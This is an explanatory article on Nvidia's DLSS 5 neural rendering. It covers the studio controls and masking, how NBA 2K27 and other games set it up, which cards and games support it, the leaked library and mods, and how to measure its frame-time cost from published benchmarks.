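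Separating structure from tone suits the way studios work. An art director decides early on whether a scene is cold or warm, noon or dusk, and those decisions mostly affect the low frequencies. What the engine doesn't have time to draw is often fine detail, so high structure with low tone adds detail and leaves the palette nearly unchanged. More tone makes sense where the engine's lighting is crude and the studio wants the model to improve it.

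In its first impressions, the studio Everstone found that DLSS 5 toned down overly bright highlights and filled in ambient light in the shadows. These changes are welcome in most scenes, but they would be a fault in a duel under a harsh midday sun or in a horror game that needs black corners.

Too much structure would probably show first on faces, as deeper lines, coarser skin and dark edges around the nose and eyes. Too much tone shows across the whole scene, for example when a grey morning turns golden or a team's dark red shifts towards orange. Settings can also be too low. Digital Citizen notes that lower values keep the output closer to the original, but the network most likely needs the same amount of computation at any setting, so a studio that chooses low values may slow its game down for a difference few players notice.

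The two settings' effects can overlap. Subsurface scattering comes under structure, yet the warmth it gives a cheek can spread smoothly across the whole face. The overlap may also depend on camera distance. A shadow three pixels wide in a view of the full court may be 100 pixels wide in a close-up. If Nvidia divides the frequencies at a fixed number of pixels, control of that shadow would shift from one setting towards the other as the camera approaches, so artists should try the same values at several distances.

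### Masking parts of the frame

One pair of values often doesn't suit the whole frame. Everstone describes settings that made the environment more striking but moved faces away from their intended look. A mask solves this by varying the strength across the picture. In the simplest form, each pixel gets a number from 0 to 1, where 0 leaves the engine's pixel unchanged and 1 applies the full effect.

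The model can make a mask itself by recognising what is in the frame, which Nvidia calls semantic masking. A studio can strengthen the effect on the surroundings and reduce it on characters, or do the opposite, without preparing anything in the engine. That makes it attractive for an older game whose artists have moved on to other work.

Recognition can fail. For example, the feature might treat a statue, a mascot costume or a face on a poster as a character. HotHardware thought it worked well in Nvidia's demonstration but wanted to see it in a scene with more than one character.

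A mask from the engine requires no object recognition, because the engine already records which object covers each pixel. TechSpot reported that in the SIGGRAPH demonstration, bottles, grapes and a pitcher each had their own structure and tone values. TweakTown's *NVIDIA showcases the detailed developer controls artists will have with DLSS 5* (2026) describes an interface that displays the masked objects, lets developers group them and applies changes in real time. Developers can also turn the effect off for one object and leave it on elsewhere.

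Masking adds work for the studio, which has to decide which of a game's thousands of objects need special treatment, and the engine has to produce the mask for every frame. Transparent objects are also awkward to mask. Nvidia gives glassware and water droplets as examples of what a studio can mask, but a pixel on a wine glass also shows the table behind it, and the same mask value has to apply to both.

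A low-resolution mask can cause problems at the edges of objects. If the engine draws the mask at 1920 by 1080 for a 4K picture, each mask pixel covers four pixels of the final image. That is detailed enough for a bottle but too coarse for loose hair. A poor mask would leave a thin bright or dark outline that moves with the object.

Even an accurate mask can look wrong if the studio strengthens the effect on a room but turns it off for a person standing there. The person and the room may no longer seem to be in the same light, which makes the person look pasted in. Reducing the effect on the character is usually better than turning it off, and a gradual transition is safer than a hard edge.

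### Checking the result in motion

Everstone's artists check each scene to see whether characters remain recognisable, whether fabric, leather and metal still look different from one another, and whether the new light disturbs the mood. They then discuss the results with the engineers and try again. According to HotHardware, Nvidia's own standard is that DLSS 5 may change the image so long as "it does not change the story". That is a sensible aim but hard to test, so Everstone's checks are more useful to someone judging a scene on a monitor.

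Gaijin tuned DLSS 5 to match a reference look for War Thunder, paying attention to vehicle markings, worn surfaces and material properties. It judged picture quality and speed separately for air, ground and naval combat. This is worth copying, because settings that work for a tank may not work for a ship or an aircraft. An aircraft may cover only a few dozen pixels against an empty sky, while a muddy, scratched tank fills half the screen and a ship sits in moving water full of reflections.

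The studio should test the effect in motion, not just in still pictures, with the camera turning and people walking behind pillars and coming out again. TechSpot says the model can still infer details wrongly when objects are hidden. If the mask is automatic, the studio should also check what happens when an arm passes in front of a face, since the effect would flicker if the mask briefly lost the face.

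If a game can replay a recorded match with the same camera, the studio can run the replay twice and change only structure intensity. Because DLSS 5's output is consistent, any difference in the picture then comes from that setting, provided the engine repeats the scene exactly.

A studio should repeat the check when the model changes, because the same settings can produce different pictures with new weights. NBA 2K27, for example, received a new model in October. The test should also measure speed. Everstone advises developers to allow for DLSS 5 early in their rendering budgets.

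### How Visual Concepts set up NBA 2K27

Visual Concepts wanted NBA 2K27 to feel as close as possible to a real NBA or WNBA broadcast, and its athletes' faces come from scans of the real people. The real faces give the artists a target, but millions of basketball fans know those faces and will notice if a star looks slightly wrong.

Peter Kavic, a senior producer at the studio, described the procedure in a statement for Nvidia. The team first set an overall tone and style to match the game's existing art direction. It then fine-tuned detail on the characters with a "per pixel uplift control mask", which sets how much DLSS 5 adds at each pixel. Kavic valued the level of control most, and said the team gave the characters special attention because it wanted to "respect their likeness with the utmost care".

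The mask matters because a likeness depends on shadow and skin colour as well as the shape of the head. A darker shadow under the brow can make the eyes look deeper set, and a shift in tone can change the colour of a real person's skin.

A per-pixel mask can vary within a single face. It could allow the full effect on an ear, less on the cheeks and very little around the eyes. Kavic doesn't explain how the studio makes its mask. One common technique would be to paint the values onto the face as a greyscale image, as artists paint skin colour, and let the engine draw that image along with the head. The values would then stay in place on the face as the player turns and runs.

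Kavic also credited DLSS 5 with better materials and lighting and "a real jump to photorealism across the game". Both statements appeared in Nvidia's publicity, and Visual Concepts is Nvidia's launch partner. They are good evidence of which tools the studio used, but weaker evidence of how well the tools worked. They include no settings and don't identify the model, so another studio can copy the order of work but not the settings.

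### What the player can change, and what nobody can

Players of NBA 2K27 can turn DLSS 5 on or off, and Nvidia intends this to be the general pattern. Everstone plans to let players of Where Winds Meet choose the model as well. This allows for different tastes, but the artists have to check every scene with every model, including ones they would not have picked.

Hobbyists who put the leaked DLSS 5 file into other games bypass this work. *NVIDIA Details How DLSS 5 Developer Controls Tame AI Over-Rendering* (Killian, 2026) describes such modifications as one reason the controls matter so much. A game that never supported DLSS 5 has no masks, and no artist has chosen its settings. Screenshots from these modified games show what the model can do to a frame, but they are a poor guide to what a studio would release.

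A studio can adjust only the strength and location of an effect that the model learned in training. In March, PC Gamer had expected some kind of prompt that would let developers ask for particular things or restrain the model. Nvidia offered none, and the controls it has described since then don't include one. An artist can't tell DLSS 5 that a character's left ear is thicker than the right, that a coat is waxed cotton and not leather, or that a grey patch on a chin is ash.

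If the model renders the ash as stubble, the artist can try another model, lower the structure intensity or mask the chin. The artist can also change the game's own picture, perhaps by lightening the ash or improving the light on it, to make the model more likely to render it correctly. None of these steps lets the artist specify that the mark is ash. Masking the chin completely restores the ash as the studio drew it, but removes the new lighting there.

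Nvidia says it is expanding its models and controls in response to studios' feedback. More masks and sliders would let artists limit the effect of a mistake more precisely, but preventing the mistake would require a way to give the model information about the scene that isn't in the frame.

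## Which games and graphics cards can run it

By early December 2026, four games officially supported DLSS 5: NBA 2K27, Hogwarts Legacy, War Thunder and Where Winds Meet. Any GeForce RTX 50 card can run it. Nvidia has promised it for the previous generation, the RTX 40 cards, but has not delivered it yet. Hobbyists have used a leaked copy to run it on even older cards.

### Switching it on in NBA 2K27

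2K, the game's publisher, names two requirements: an RTX 50 card and the graphics driver that Nvidia released on 3 September. The instructions for players in NVIDIA's *NBA2K27 DLSS 5 Poster Challenge* (2026), a screenshot competition, specify version 616.64. The steps are short:

1. Install Game Ready Driver 616.64 or a newer one, through the NVIDIA app or from Nvidia's website.
2. In the game's main menu, open Features and then Video Settings.
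3. Turn on DLSS Neural Rendering.
4. Choose settings for Super Resolution, Frame Generation and Reflex.

The F9 key then turns the neural rendering pass off and on during play. It also works in replays, which are better for comparison because a player can watch the same dunk with the pass on and off.

According to Nvidia's launch article, installing the driver makes the "DLSS Neural Rendering" menu entry appear, so the driver version is the first thing to check if the entry is missing on a PC with an RTX 50 card.

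The same driver now lets RTX 50 owners combine Dynamic Multi Frame Generation with a frame rate limiter or with V-Sync, which keeps new frames in step with the display. According to Nvidia's driver notes, this also requires the latest NVIDIA app and Streamline 2.14 or newer, which downloads automatically after a restart.

All RTX 50 cards can run DLSS 5, but Nvidia doesn't recommend every card for every screen resolution. TweakTown lists the RTX 5060 and 5060 Ti for 1920 by 1080 pixels (1080p), and the RTX 5070 and 5070 Ti for 2560 by 1440. The 1080p recommendation omits the RTX 5050, the cheapest card. Nvidia says "virtually all" RTX 50 owners can play at 1080p with ray tracing and DLSS 5 at the highest preset, which leaves room for an exception.

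These recommendations refer to the output resolution, which alone determines how many pixels the pass has to process. Someone with an RTX 5060 and a 4K monitor could reduce that number by setting the game to output 1080p, though the picture would be softer. Choosing a lower Super Resolution mode wouldn't reduce it.

A laptop card is slower than the desktop card with the same model number. VideoGamers quotes Nvidia's figures for Where Winds Meet at 2560 by 1440 as up to 570 frames per second on desktop cards, and up to 320 on a laptop RTX 5090 with lower graphics settings.

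2K supports DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 "exclusively" on RTX 50 hardware, which rules out AMD, Intel and older Nvidia cards. The game can run without DLSS 5.

### Playing through GeForce NOW

DLSS 5 on GeForce NOW requires an Ultimate membership and an RTX 5080-class server in a region where Nvidia runs the service itself. Partner companies run it in some countries, and subscribers there may want to ask whether DLSS 5 is available before paying for the higher tier.

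The game runs on Nvidia's server, so the subscriber's own device hardly matters and Nvidia takes care of the graphics driver. Nvidia also sells a day pass and deducts its price from the first month of a membership. For someone with an RTX 40 card or a Mac, a day on the right tier is a cheap way to find out whether the effect is worth having. Where Winds Meet also offers DLSS 5 through the cloud, according to VideoGamers.

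Streaming is less suitable than a local card for judging fine detail, because the service compresses the video before sending it, and compression tends to remove the kind of faint texture and thin shadow that DLSS 5 adds. A player who sees little difference when streaming might see more on a local card.

### Games promised in March and games delivered

In its March announcement, Nvidia named fifteen games and nine companies. By early December, four games had official support, two from that list plus NBA 2K27 and War Thunder.

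| Company | Games named in March | Official support by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Bethesda | Starfield; The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Remastered | None |
| Capcom | Resident Evil Requiem | None |
| Hotta Studio | NTE: Neverness to Everness | None |
| NCSOFT | AION 2; Cinder City | None |
| NetEase | Justice; Naraka: Bladepoint; Sea of Remnants; Where Winds Meet | Where Winds Meet (24 November) |
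| S-GAME | Phantom Blade Zero | None |
| Tencent | Delta Force | None |
| Ubisoft | Assassin's Creed Shadows | None |
| Warner Bros. Games | Hogwarts Legacy | Hogwarts Legacy (5 November) |
| Not among the nine companies | Black State | None |
| 2K | None | NBA 2K27 (3 September) |
| Gaijin Entertainment | None | War Thunder (12 November) |

Nvidia promised only that DLSS 5 would arrive in the autumn, and it did. It never gave dates for individual games, so it has not missed a deadline for the thirteen still outstanding. But a player who bought an RTX 50 card in March to use DLSS 5 in Starfield or Resident Evil Requiem is still waiting. Both games featured in the March preview, and executives from Bethesda, Capcom and Ubisoft praised the technology in the announcement. Their statements were less definite than the list of games, however. Todd Howard of Bethesda wrote that the studio would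 "look to bring" DLSS 5 to Starfield.

A company's name on the list doesn't mean all its new games will have DLSS 5 either. Capcom's Onimusha: Way of the Sword came out within a day of NBA 2K27, and Nvidia's driver notes cover both games. For Onimusha, they list Super Resolution, Multi Frame Generation, DLAA and Reflex, but not DLSS 5.

Official support stood still for two months after the launch. As late as 4 November, GamesRadar+'s *Official DLSS 5 support arrives in more games* counted NBA 2K27 as the only supported game. Three more followed in under three weeks:

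- **Hogwarts Legacy** received its update on 5 November. Nvidia had announced it on 13 October, and the timing suits the publisher, since HBO's Harry Potter series starts on 26 December.
- **War Thunder** was a late surprise. Kicevski (2026), in *War Thunder Will Add NVIDIA DLSS 5 With Eagle's Shadow*, reported on 3 November that support would come with the game's next major update. By 12 November it had arrived, alongside a new driver, as Słomski reported. The game is free, so anyone with an RTX 50 card can try DLSS 5 there without buying anything.
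- **Where Winds Meet** followed on 23 November in the United States and on 24 November elsewhere. It needs driver 621.24 or newer and the latest version of the game. With more than 100 million players worldwide, it gives DLSS 5 a far larger potential audience, though only some of those players own a suitable card.

All three came after Nvidia released its faster model in mid-October. Studios may have been waiting for it, since a feature that runs in half the time is easier to fit into a finished game, but none of the three developers has said so.

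On 24 November VideoGamers listed the same four games, and there appears to have been no fifth by early December.

### RTX Spark and RTX Remix

RTX Spark is a new class of slim Windows PCs, including laptops, that Nvidia designed for running AI locally, creative work and games. Nvidia announced DLSS 5 for them on 13 October, together with the Hogwarts Legacy update, and has since put the machines on sale. VideoGamers' report of 24 November is the first to clearly tie Spark support to a particular released game, Where Winds Meet. 2K lists only RTX 50 cards for DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27, so Spark owners should check for support before buying that game for the effect.

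Modders, the hobbyists who alter existing games, use Nvidia's RTX Remix to give old PC games new materials and path-traced lighting. DLSS 5 would suit RTX Remix technically, because the model gives better results when the lighting in its input is accurate. Using it there would also leave the artistic decisions to a modder, often many years after the original studio finished the game.

It is uncertain when DLSS 5 will come to Remix. Nvidia included "rtx remix dlss 5" among the keywords for its 13 October announcement. It later advertised Remix 1.6 as available for GeForce cards and RTX Spark, but didn't mention DLSS 5 in that notice. Modders who want Remix for DLSS 5 should check the release notes rather than assume that version 1.6 includes it.

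### Nvidia's promise to RTX 40 owners

Nvidia originally planned DLSS 5 only for the RTX 50 cards, which use its Blackwell chip design, but almost immediately decided to include the RTX 40 cards as well. Spokesperson Rajal Maharaj confirmed the change on 4 September, according to Hardware Compass' *Az RTX 40-es kártyák is megkapják a DLSS 5-öt* (2026).

Maharaj gave no timetable. Tom's Hardware's *DLSS 5 officially launches inside NBA 2K27* used "soon" in its headline but said in the text that the exact date was unknown. A day later, TweakTown's *DLSS 5 is officially coming to RTX 40 series GPUs* (2026) reported that Nvidia would finish optimising DLSS 5 for the RTX 50 cards before bringing it to the RTX 40 series.

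The order makes sense, because if engineers are still changing the model every few weeks, tuning each version for two chip designs doubles part of the work. But the condition can't be measured, since Nvidia named no frame rate, card or date that would count as finished. In its launch article, Nvidia even boasted that the "optimization curve isn't flattening out". Taken literally, the condition could delay RTX 40 support for as long as Nvidia keeps finding improvements.

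October was the obvious time for Nvidia to declare the condition met, since the new model roughly halved the GPU overhead on RTX 50 cards, but it did not. TechRadar's *'Half the GPU overhead' with 'comparable visual fidelity'* welcomed the model and noted in the same headline that gamers wanted it on more cards. In November, GamesRadar+ advised owners of "40 or 50 Series graphics cards" to take note of the three new games, which could easily suggest that RTX 40 support had begun. VideoGamers' later list for Where Winds Meet includes RTX 50, RTX Spark and GeForce NOW, but not RTX 40.

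The promise was therefore still unfulfilled in early December. Someone who already owns an RTX 4080 can wait, but the promise is not a good enough reason to buy an RTX 40 card for DLSS 5 today, even though new cards have become expensive. Hardware Compass put the RTX 5090 at close to 5,000 dollars in early September.

Nvidia has not promised DLSS 5 support for RTX 30 or RTX 20 cards. NoypiGeeks described the RTX 30 and RTX 40 cards as locked out at launch, and Nvidia has changed its mind only about the RTX 40.

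### How the library leaked

Visual Concepts let buyers of the deluxe edition of NBA 2K27 play it nine days before the general release. Their copies already contained the DLSS 5 library, a file of code and neural network data that a game loads when it needs the feature.

Renan Maniero found an apparent DLSS 5 file in NBA 2K27. Hardware Compass' *DLSS 5 nyomaira bukkantak az NBA 2K27 fájljaiban* (2026), published on 27 August, reported that Windows identified the file as "NVIDIA DLSSNR" and that it was dated 26 August. The last two letters fit "neural rendering". The file was about three times the size of the libraries for DLSS 4 Super Resolution. A GeForce driver had already contained references to the feature in May.

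The game's menu had no DLSS 5 option at that point, which fits Nvidia's later explanation that the September driver makes the option appear. The studio had evidently shipped the file early to be ready for launch day, and the file wasn't supposed to work without the driver.

It did so for about a day. Hardware Compass' *Kiszivárgott az Nvidia DLSS 5 technológiája* (2026) reported on 28 August that a developer of RenoDX, a modding toolkit, had DLSS 5 running in Control, a 2019 action game that Nvidia had never named for it. The modded version had seven sliders for style and intensity, while NBA 2K27 players would get only an on/off switch. It worked only on Blackwell cards. Tom's Hardware's *Modders get leaked DLSS 5 running in Control* reported that DLSS 5 cut an RTX 5070 Ti's frame rate at 4K from 71 to 35 frames per second.

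TechSpot's *Modders got Nvidia's controversial DLSS 5 running early* (2026) likewise stressed the loss of speed. Wilson (2026), in *DLSS 5 has leaked*, thought it more important that PC players could now see how the technology behaved in real games. Until then the public had mostly depended on scenes Nvidia had selected, but hobbyists could now pick unflattering ones.

The mods spread quickly because any game with Super Resolution already produces the main inputs that DLSS 5 needs. A modder doesn't have to rebuild the game's lighting or obtain its source code. By early November, modders had been putting DLSS 5 "in everything lately", according to GamesRadar+, while the official list still had one entry.

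### Why older cards run it slowly

By 4 September, modders had also got the library working on older generations of cards that Nvidia had excluded, but it ran drastically slower, Hardware Compass reported. On RTX 20 and RTX 30 cards, much of the slowdown comes from the way the chip stores numbers.

A neural network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, which Nvidia's cards carry out in their Tensor Cores. Each Tensor Core has circuits for particular number formats. FP8 stores a number in eight bits. In its most common variant, one bit holds the sign, four hold the scale and three hold the digits. FP16 uses sixteen bits, ten of them for the digits. Between 1 and 2, this variant of FP8 has only eight values, 0.125 apart, while FP16 has 1,024. So 1.30 becomes 1.25 in FP8 and about 1.2998 in FP16.

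A network can usually tolerate such coarse rounding because each result combines many numbers whose rounding errors partly cancel, and designers can train the network with the rounding in place. In return, a Tensor Core that supports both formats completes about twice as many FP8 operations as FP16 operations in the same time.

Nvidia introduced FP8 on GeForce cards with the RTX 40 generation. The Tensor Cores in RTX 20 and RTX 30 cards have no circuits for it, so modders had to run the model in FP16 on those cards. The conversion doesn't harm the picture because FP16 can represent every FP8 value exactly.

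The conversion slows the network down. The card loses the doubled arithmetic speed and has to move twice as much data. If nearly all of the 158 MB file consists of one-byte parameters, they take up about 316 MB in FP16. That is a small part of a graphics card's memory, but the intermediate results double too. In the earlier example of a 4K frame cut into 32,400 squares, if the network describes each square with 1,024 numbers, one layer's results occupy 33 MB in FP8 and 66 MB in FP16. The card has to write and read that much data for each layer, all within milliseconds.

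The older chips are also slower in general. In an invented example, a pass that takes 8 milliseconds on a recent card might take 16 without FP8, and 32 on a chip that also has half the Tensor Core speed. That would limit the game to about 31 frames per second, even if the engine took no time to draw each frame.

RTX 40 cards don't have this problem because they support FP8. TweakTown's *DLSS 5's performance has improved by a factor of 5X* describes the model as aimed at RTX 50 cards but compatible with the RTX 40. The RTX 40 mainly lacks tuning. Programmers write a network's operations as small programs called kernels and adjust them to the memory and timing of one chip design. A library that contains kernels only for Blackwell won't run on another chip design, even if that chip could do the arithmetic.

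The restriction to RTX 50 cards was therefore a decision about software and speed, not a hard technical limit. If the older chips had lacked something essential, hobbyists could not have got DLSS 5 running on them in about a week. Nvidia's motive is harder to determine. It had a good technical reason, since DLSS 5 is demanding even on the newest cards and a company is responsible for how well a feature runs on the cards it officially supports. It also had a commercial reason to reserve the feature for the cards it most wants to sell. The mods' slow performance on older cards is consistent with both.

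### Why a mod is a poor preview of an official version

Modded games lack the masks and settings a studio would choose, and GamesRadar+ compares the effect in them to a blanket over the artwork. Gaijin runs DLSS 5 before War Thunder's engine draws the interface, but a modder without access to the engine may have to run it afterwards, when the model can also alter health bars and text. If the mod passes on incomplete motion vectors, moving objects may smear. Viewers could easily mistake either fault for a flaw in the model.

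Frame rates from mods are just as hard to generalize. The RTX 5070 Ti result in Control comes from a pre-release library in a game that nobody had prepared for it, whereas a studio can reduce other work to make room for the pass. The early mods also predate the October model. Judging how Hogwarts Legacy runs on an RTX 5070 Ti therefore requires a test of that game from November or later, not an August clip of Control.

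## How to measure what it costs in frame rate

NVIDIA's headline result for DLSS 5 is 370 frames per second in NBA 2K27, at 4K on an RTX 5090 with the Ultra preset and ray tracing. The footnotes to NVIDIA's chart, which TechSpot checked before the launch, list 6X frame generation and Super Resolution in Performance mode. At 6X, the card renders about 62 of those 370 frames.

To measure how much the neural rendering pass lowers the frame rate, a tester has to run the game with the pass on and off and keep everything else the same. Several reviewers did this in the first days of September, but their results apply only to the launch version of the model.

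### Why frame generation has to be off

Another Nvidia slide compares the 370 frames per second with 227 when DLSS is off, all rendered by the engine at full 4K resolution. Turning DLSS on raised the displayed frame rate by 63% but cut the number of frames the engine rendered by 73%, from 227 per second to 62. Neither percentage shows how much DLSS 5 alone changes the frame rate, because the run with DLSS on also used Super Resolution and frame generation. TechSpot noted that Nvidia had published no comparison in which only DLSS 5 changed.

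Leaving 6X frame generation on in both runs would still understate the time the pass adds, because the pass processes each rendered frame once while the frame counter registers six displayed frames for it. If the pass added 7.9 milliseconds to each rendered frame, the measured increase would be only about 1.3 milliseconds per displayed frame.

Dividing the displayed rate by six corrects for this, but the result is still lower than what the card can render with frame generation off. In Notebookcheck's *Nvidia DLSS 5 on an RTX 5090 laptop*, the laptop rendered 56.8 frames per second with DLSS 5 on and frame generation off at 2560 by 1440 pixels (1440p). At 6X it displayed 217.4 frames per second, of which it rendered only 36.2. Each rendered frame took 27.6 milliseconds instead of 17.6, because the card also had to make five extra frames. The delay between a button press and its result also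 grew, from 61 milliseconds at 2X to 75 at 6X.

Desktop cards show a similar gap between Nvidia's figures and those from TechSpot's launch test, which left frame generation off. All the numbers below are rendered frames per second with DLSS 5 on.

| Card | 1080p, Nvidia ÷ 6 | 1080p, TechSpot | 1440p, Nvidia ÷ 6 | 1440p, TechSpot | 4K, Nvidia ÷ 6 | 4K, TechSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 133 | 182 | 99 | 134 | 62 | 76 |
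| RTX 5080 | 100 | 142 | 69 | 102 | 39 | 53 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 88 | 126 | 59 | 86 | – | 44 |
| RTX 5070 | 64 | just over 100 | 44 | 67 | – | 33 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 54 | 78 | – | 50 | – | – |
| RTX 5060 | 43 | 73 | – | 46 | – | 21 |
| RTX 5050 | – | under 60 | – | 33 | – | – |

Frame generation probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since the two testers played different scenes and used some different settings. For example, TechSpot ran the RTX 5060 and 5050 on the Low preset. The table is still a useful check on the advertised numbers. The 258 frames per second that TweakTown reported for the RTX 5060 at 1080p include 43 rendered frames.

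### Turning frame rates into frame times

Frame rates can't simply be subtracted from one another, because a frame per second is worth a different amount of time at different speeds. Going from 200 to 190 frames per second adds about a quarter of a millisecond to each frame, while going from 40 to 30 adds more than eight. The solution is to convert both results into frame times first:

cost of DLSS 5 in milliseconds = 1000 / (frame rate with it on) − 1000 / (frame rate with it off)

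In TechSpot's test, turning on DLSS 5 cut the RTX 5090's frame rate at 4K from 192 to 76 frames per second. The time per frame rose from 5.2 to 13.2 milliseconds, a difference TechSpot puts at 7.9 milliseconds. Hardware Compass' *Kiszivárgott a DLSS 5* (2026) reports that Nvidia's technical documentation gives 8 milliseconds for a 4K frame.

The time DLSS 5 adds to each frame stays nearly the same when the game's other settings change. TechSpot switched an RTX 5060 Ti at 1440p from DLAA to Super Resolution in Quality mode. This raised the frame rate from 129 to 165 fps without DLSS 5, but only from 46 to 50 fps with it. In both modes, DLSS 5 added about 14 milliseconds per frame, as expected if it always works on the full output picture.

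The subtraction can understate the time DLSS 5 takes when something other than the graphics card limits the frame rate. The processor prepares each frame while the graphics card draws the previous one, and the slower of the two determines the frame rate. Suppose the processor needs 5 milliseconds per frame and the graphics card needs 4. If DLSS 5 adds 3 milliseconds to the card's work, the frame time rises from 5 milliseconds to 7. The test shows an increase of only 2 milliseconds because the card was previously idle for 1 millisecond per frame.

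This happened with the RTX 5090 at 1440p. TechSpot measured 134 frames per second with DLSS 5 on, 40% fewer than with it off. That implies about 223 with it off, and an extra 3.0 milliseconds per frame with it on. TechSpot recognised that the run with DLSS 5 off had hit another limit and estimated the true increase at 3.6 milliseconds. NBA 2K27 also appears to have a cap of 240 frames per second, which distorts results from fast cards in the same way.

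The game has no built-in benchmark, so anyone who wants to repeat the test has to choose a scene:

1. Turn off frame generation, V-Sync and any frame rate limiter.
2. Pick settings at which the game runs well below 240 frames per second without DLSS 5 and the graphics card is close to 100% busy.
3. Play a replay with the same camera twice, once with DLSS 5 on and once with it off.
4. Record the average frame rate of each run, convert both and subtract.

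Notebookcheck restarted a match before each run and recorded 30 seconds of similar play with CapFrameX, a measuring program.

### The cost on seven cards

TechSpot calculated how much time DLSS 5 adds to each frame on one graphics card at each level of the desktop range. For some cards it switched to DLAA so that other limits wouldn't affect the result, so the times can differ by a few tenths of a millisecond from those calculated from its published frame rates. The two columns on the right show the frame rate a game needs without DLSS 5 to reach 60 frames per second with it.

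| Card | Cost at 1440p | Cost at 4K | Speed needed for 60 fps at 1440p | Speed needed for 60 fps at 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 3.6 ms | 7.9 ms | 77 fps | 114 fps |
| RTX 5080 | 6.1 ms | 13.7 ms | 95 fps | 332 fps |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 7.8 ms | 17.0 ms | 113 fps | Impossible |
| RTX 5070 | 10.2 ms | 22.1 ms | 156 fps | Impossible |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16 GB | 14.1 ms | 31.1 ms | 387 fps | Impossible |
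| RTX 5060 | 16.9 ms | 37.8 ms | Impossible | Impossible |
| RTX 5050 | 24.0 ms | 53.1 ms | Impossible | Impossible |

On average the pass took 2.2 times as long at 4K as at 1440p. A 4K picture has 2.25 times as many pixels, so the time per pixel is almost constant and can be used to estimate the time at other resolutions. A 1080p picture has 56% of the pixels of a 1440p one, which suggests the pass would take 9.5 milliseconds on an RTX 5060. TechSpot's frame rates for that card at 1080p, 240 without DLSS 5 and 73 with it, also work out to an extra 9.5 milliseconds per frame.

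The differences between cards follow the speed of their Tensor Cores, which Nvidia gives in AI TOPS (trillions of low-precision operations per second). By this measure, the RTX 5080 is 2.4 times as fast as the RTX 5060 Ti, and TechSpot found that it completed the pass about 2.3 times as fast.

AI TOPS are a poor guide to laptop performance, however. NVIDIA's *Gaming-Laptops vergleichen*, a comparison of its mobile chips, lists 1,824 AI TOPS for the laptop RTX 5090, about the same as for a desktop RTX 5080. Notebookcheck's frame times imply that DLSS 5 added 10.9 milliseconds per frame on the laptop at 1440p and 26.2 at 4K. That is nearly twice as much as on the desktop RTX 5080 and closer to what an RTX 5070 needs. This is probably because the rating assumes a high clock speed, and a laptop can't supply enough power or cooling to hold that speed under such a heavy load.

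### Why a percentage says little

Most headlines about the cost of DLSS 5 gave a percentage. It depends as much on the game as on DLSS 5:

share of frame rate lost = cost / (frame time without DLSS 5 + cost)

On an RTX 5090 at 4K, a fast game might run at 200 frames per second, or 5 milliseconds per frame. DLSS 5 adds 7.9 milliseconds, bringing each frame to 12.9 milliseconds and cutting the frame rate by 61%, to 78 frames per second. With the same addition, a slow game running at 50 frames per second goes from 20 milliseconds per frame to 27.9, and its frame rate falls by 28%, to 36. The slow game becomes sluggish even though it loses a smaller share of its frame rate, while the fast game is still comfortable to play.

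A percentage loss measured in one game can mislead when applied to another. The PC games site DSOGaming measured losses of roughly 50–60% in NBA 2K27, and worried about what this would mean for games with path tracing. Most of those barely reach 50 frames per second at 4K on an RTX 5090, and DSOGaming estimated that halving this would leave 25. Adding 7.9 milliseconds to each 20-millisecond frame instead leaves about 36 frames per second. That is 44% higher than DSOGaming's estimate, though still too slow for many players.

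Tests of the leaked version in other games show the same pattern. *Nvidia DLSS 5 tanks performance and guzzles power, according to GPU benchmarks*, from Club386, summarises Tom's Hardware's tests on Nvidia's RTX 5090 Founders Edition. Hogwarts Legacy, without path tracing, lost 48% of its frame rate and fell to 63 frames per second. Control and Cyberpunk 2077, both with path tracing, lost 42%. Adding the same time to a longer frame always causes a smaller percentage loss, which would explain the smaller drop with path tracing that Club386 found surprising.

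You can use the same arithmetic to work out whether a game can reach 60 frames per second with DLSS 5. At that speed each frame may take 16.7 milliseconds, so the engine has 16.7 milliseconds minus the time DLSS 5 takes to do everything else. On an RTX 5090 at 4K, that leaves 8.8 milliseconds, so the game must run at 114 frames per second without DLSS 5 to reach 60 with it. On an RTX 5080 it leaves about 3 milliseconds, which few modern games could manage at 4K. If DLSS 5 alone takes more than 16.7 milliseconds, no change to the game's settings can bring it to 60 frames per second.

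With the launch version, the RTX 5070 Ti slightly exceeded that limit at 4K, as did the RTX 5060 at 1440p. The limit for 30 frames per second is 33.3 milliseconds, and the RTX 5060 and 5050 exceeded even that at 4K.

### Why the launch tests gave different losses

In the same game, reviewers measured frame-rate losses ranging from about a quarter, on DSOGaming's RTX 5090 at 1080p, to three quarters, on TechSpot's RTX 5050 at the same resolution. PC Gamer's *I've found DLSS 5 can slash frame rates by up to 73%* had the highest figure of any headline, measured on an RTX 5080. Digital Foundry, known for its technical analysis of games, measured losses of 51% on an RTX 5090 and 58% on an RTX 5080, both at 4K, according to Notebookcheck's *First DLSS 5 game tested*. Converting the losses to milliseconds per frame removes most of the disagreement.

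| Test | Card and resolution | Off | On | Loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | RTX 5090, 4K | 192 fps | 76 fps | 60% | 7.9 ms |
| Digital Foundry | RTX 5090, 4K | 128.4 fps | 62.7 fps | 51% | 8.2 ms |
| TechSpot | RTX 5080, 4K | 185 fps | 53 fps | 71% | 13.5 ms |
| Digital Foundry | RTX 5080, 4K | about 98 fps | about 41 fps | 58% | about 14 ms |
| Notebookcheck | RTX 5090 laptop, 4K | 104.8 fps | 28.0 fps | 73% | 26.2 ms |
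| DSOGaming | RTX 5090, 1440p | 176 fps | 108 fps | 39% | 3.6 ms |

Notebookcheck gives 8.3 milliseconds for Digital Foundry's RTX 5090, slightly more than the figure calculated from the average frame rates. For the RTX 5080, it reports only the percentage and a result barely above 40 frames per second, so the 41 in that row is an assumption.

Digital Foundry's scene or settings were more demanding than TechSpot's, since its RTX 5090 ran a third slower without DLSS 5. Turning on DLSS 5 added about 8 milliseconds per frame in both tests. DSOGaming's result at 1440p also matches TechSpot's estimate, but the match is less convincing because the CPU may have hidden part of the added time. DSOGaming's RTX 5090 was hardly faster at 1080p, where the CPU limited it to 180 frames per second.

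PC Gamer's 73% loss also fits. If DLSS 5 adds 13.7 milliseconds to each frame on an RTX 5080 at 4K, a 73% loss means that the game fell from about 197 frames per second to 53, almost exactly TechSpot's result. At 1440p, where DLSS 5 adds 6.1 milliseconds, the game would have had to start above 440 frames per second to lose 73%, and its cap is far lower than that. The 73% figure therefore almost certainly comes from 4K.

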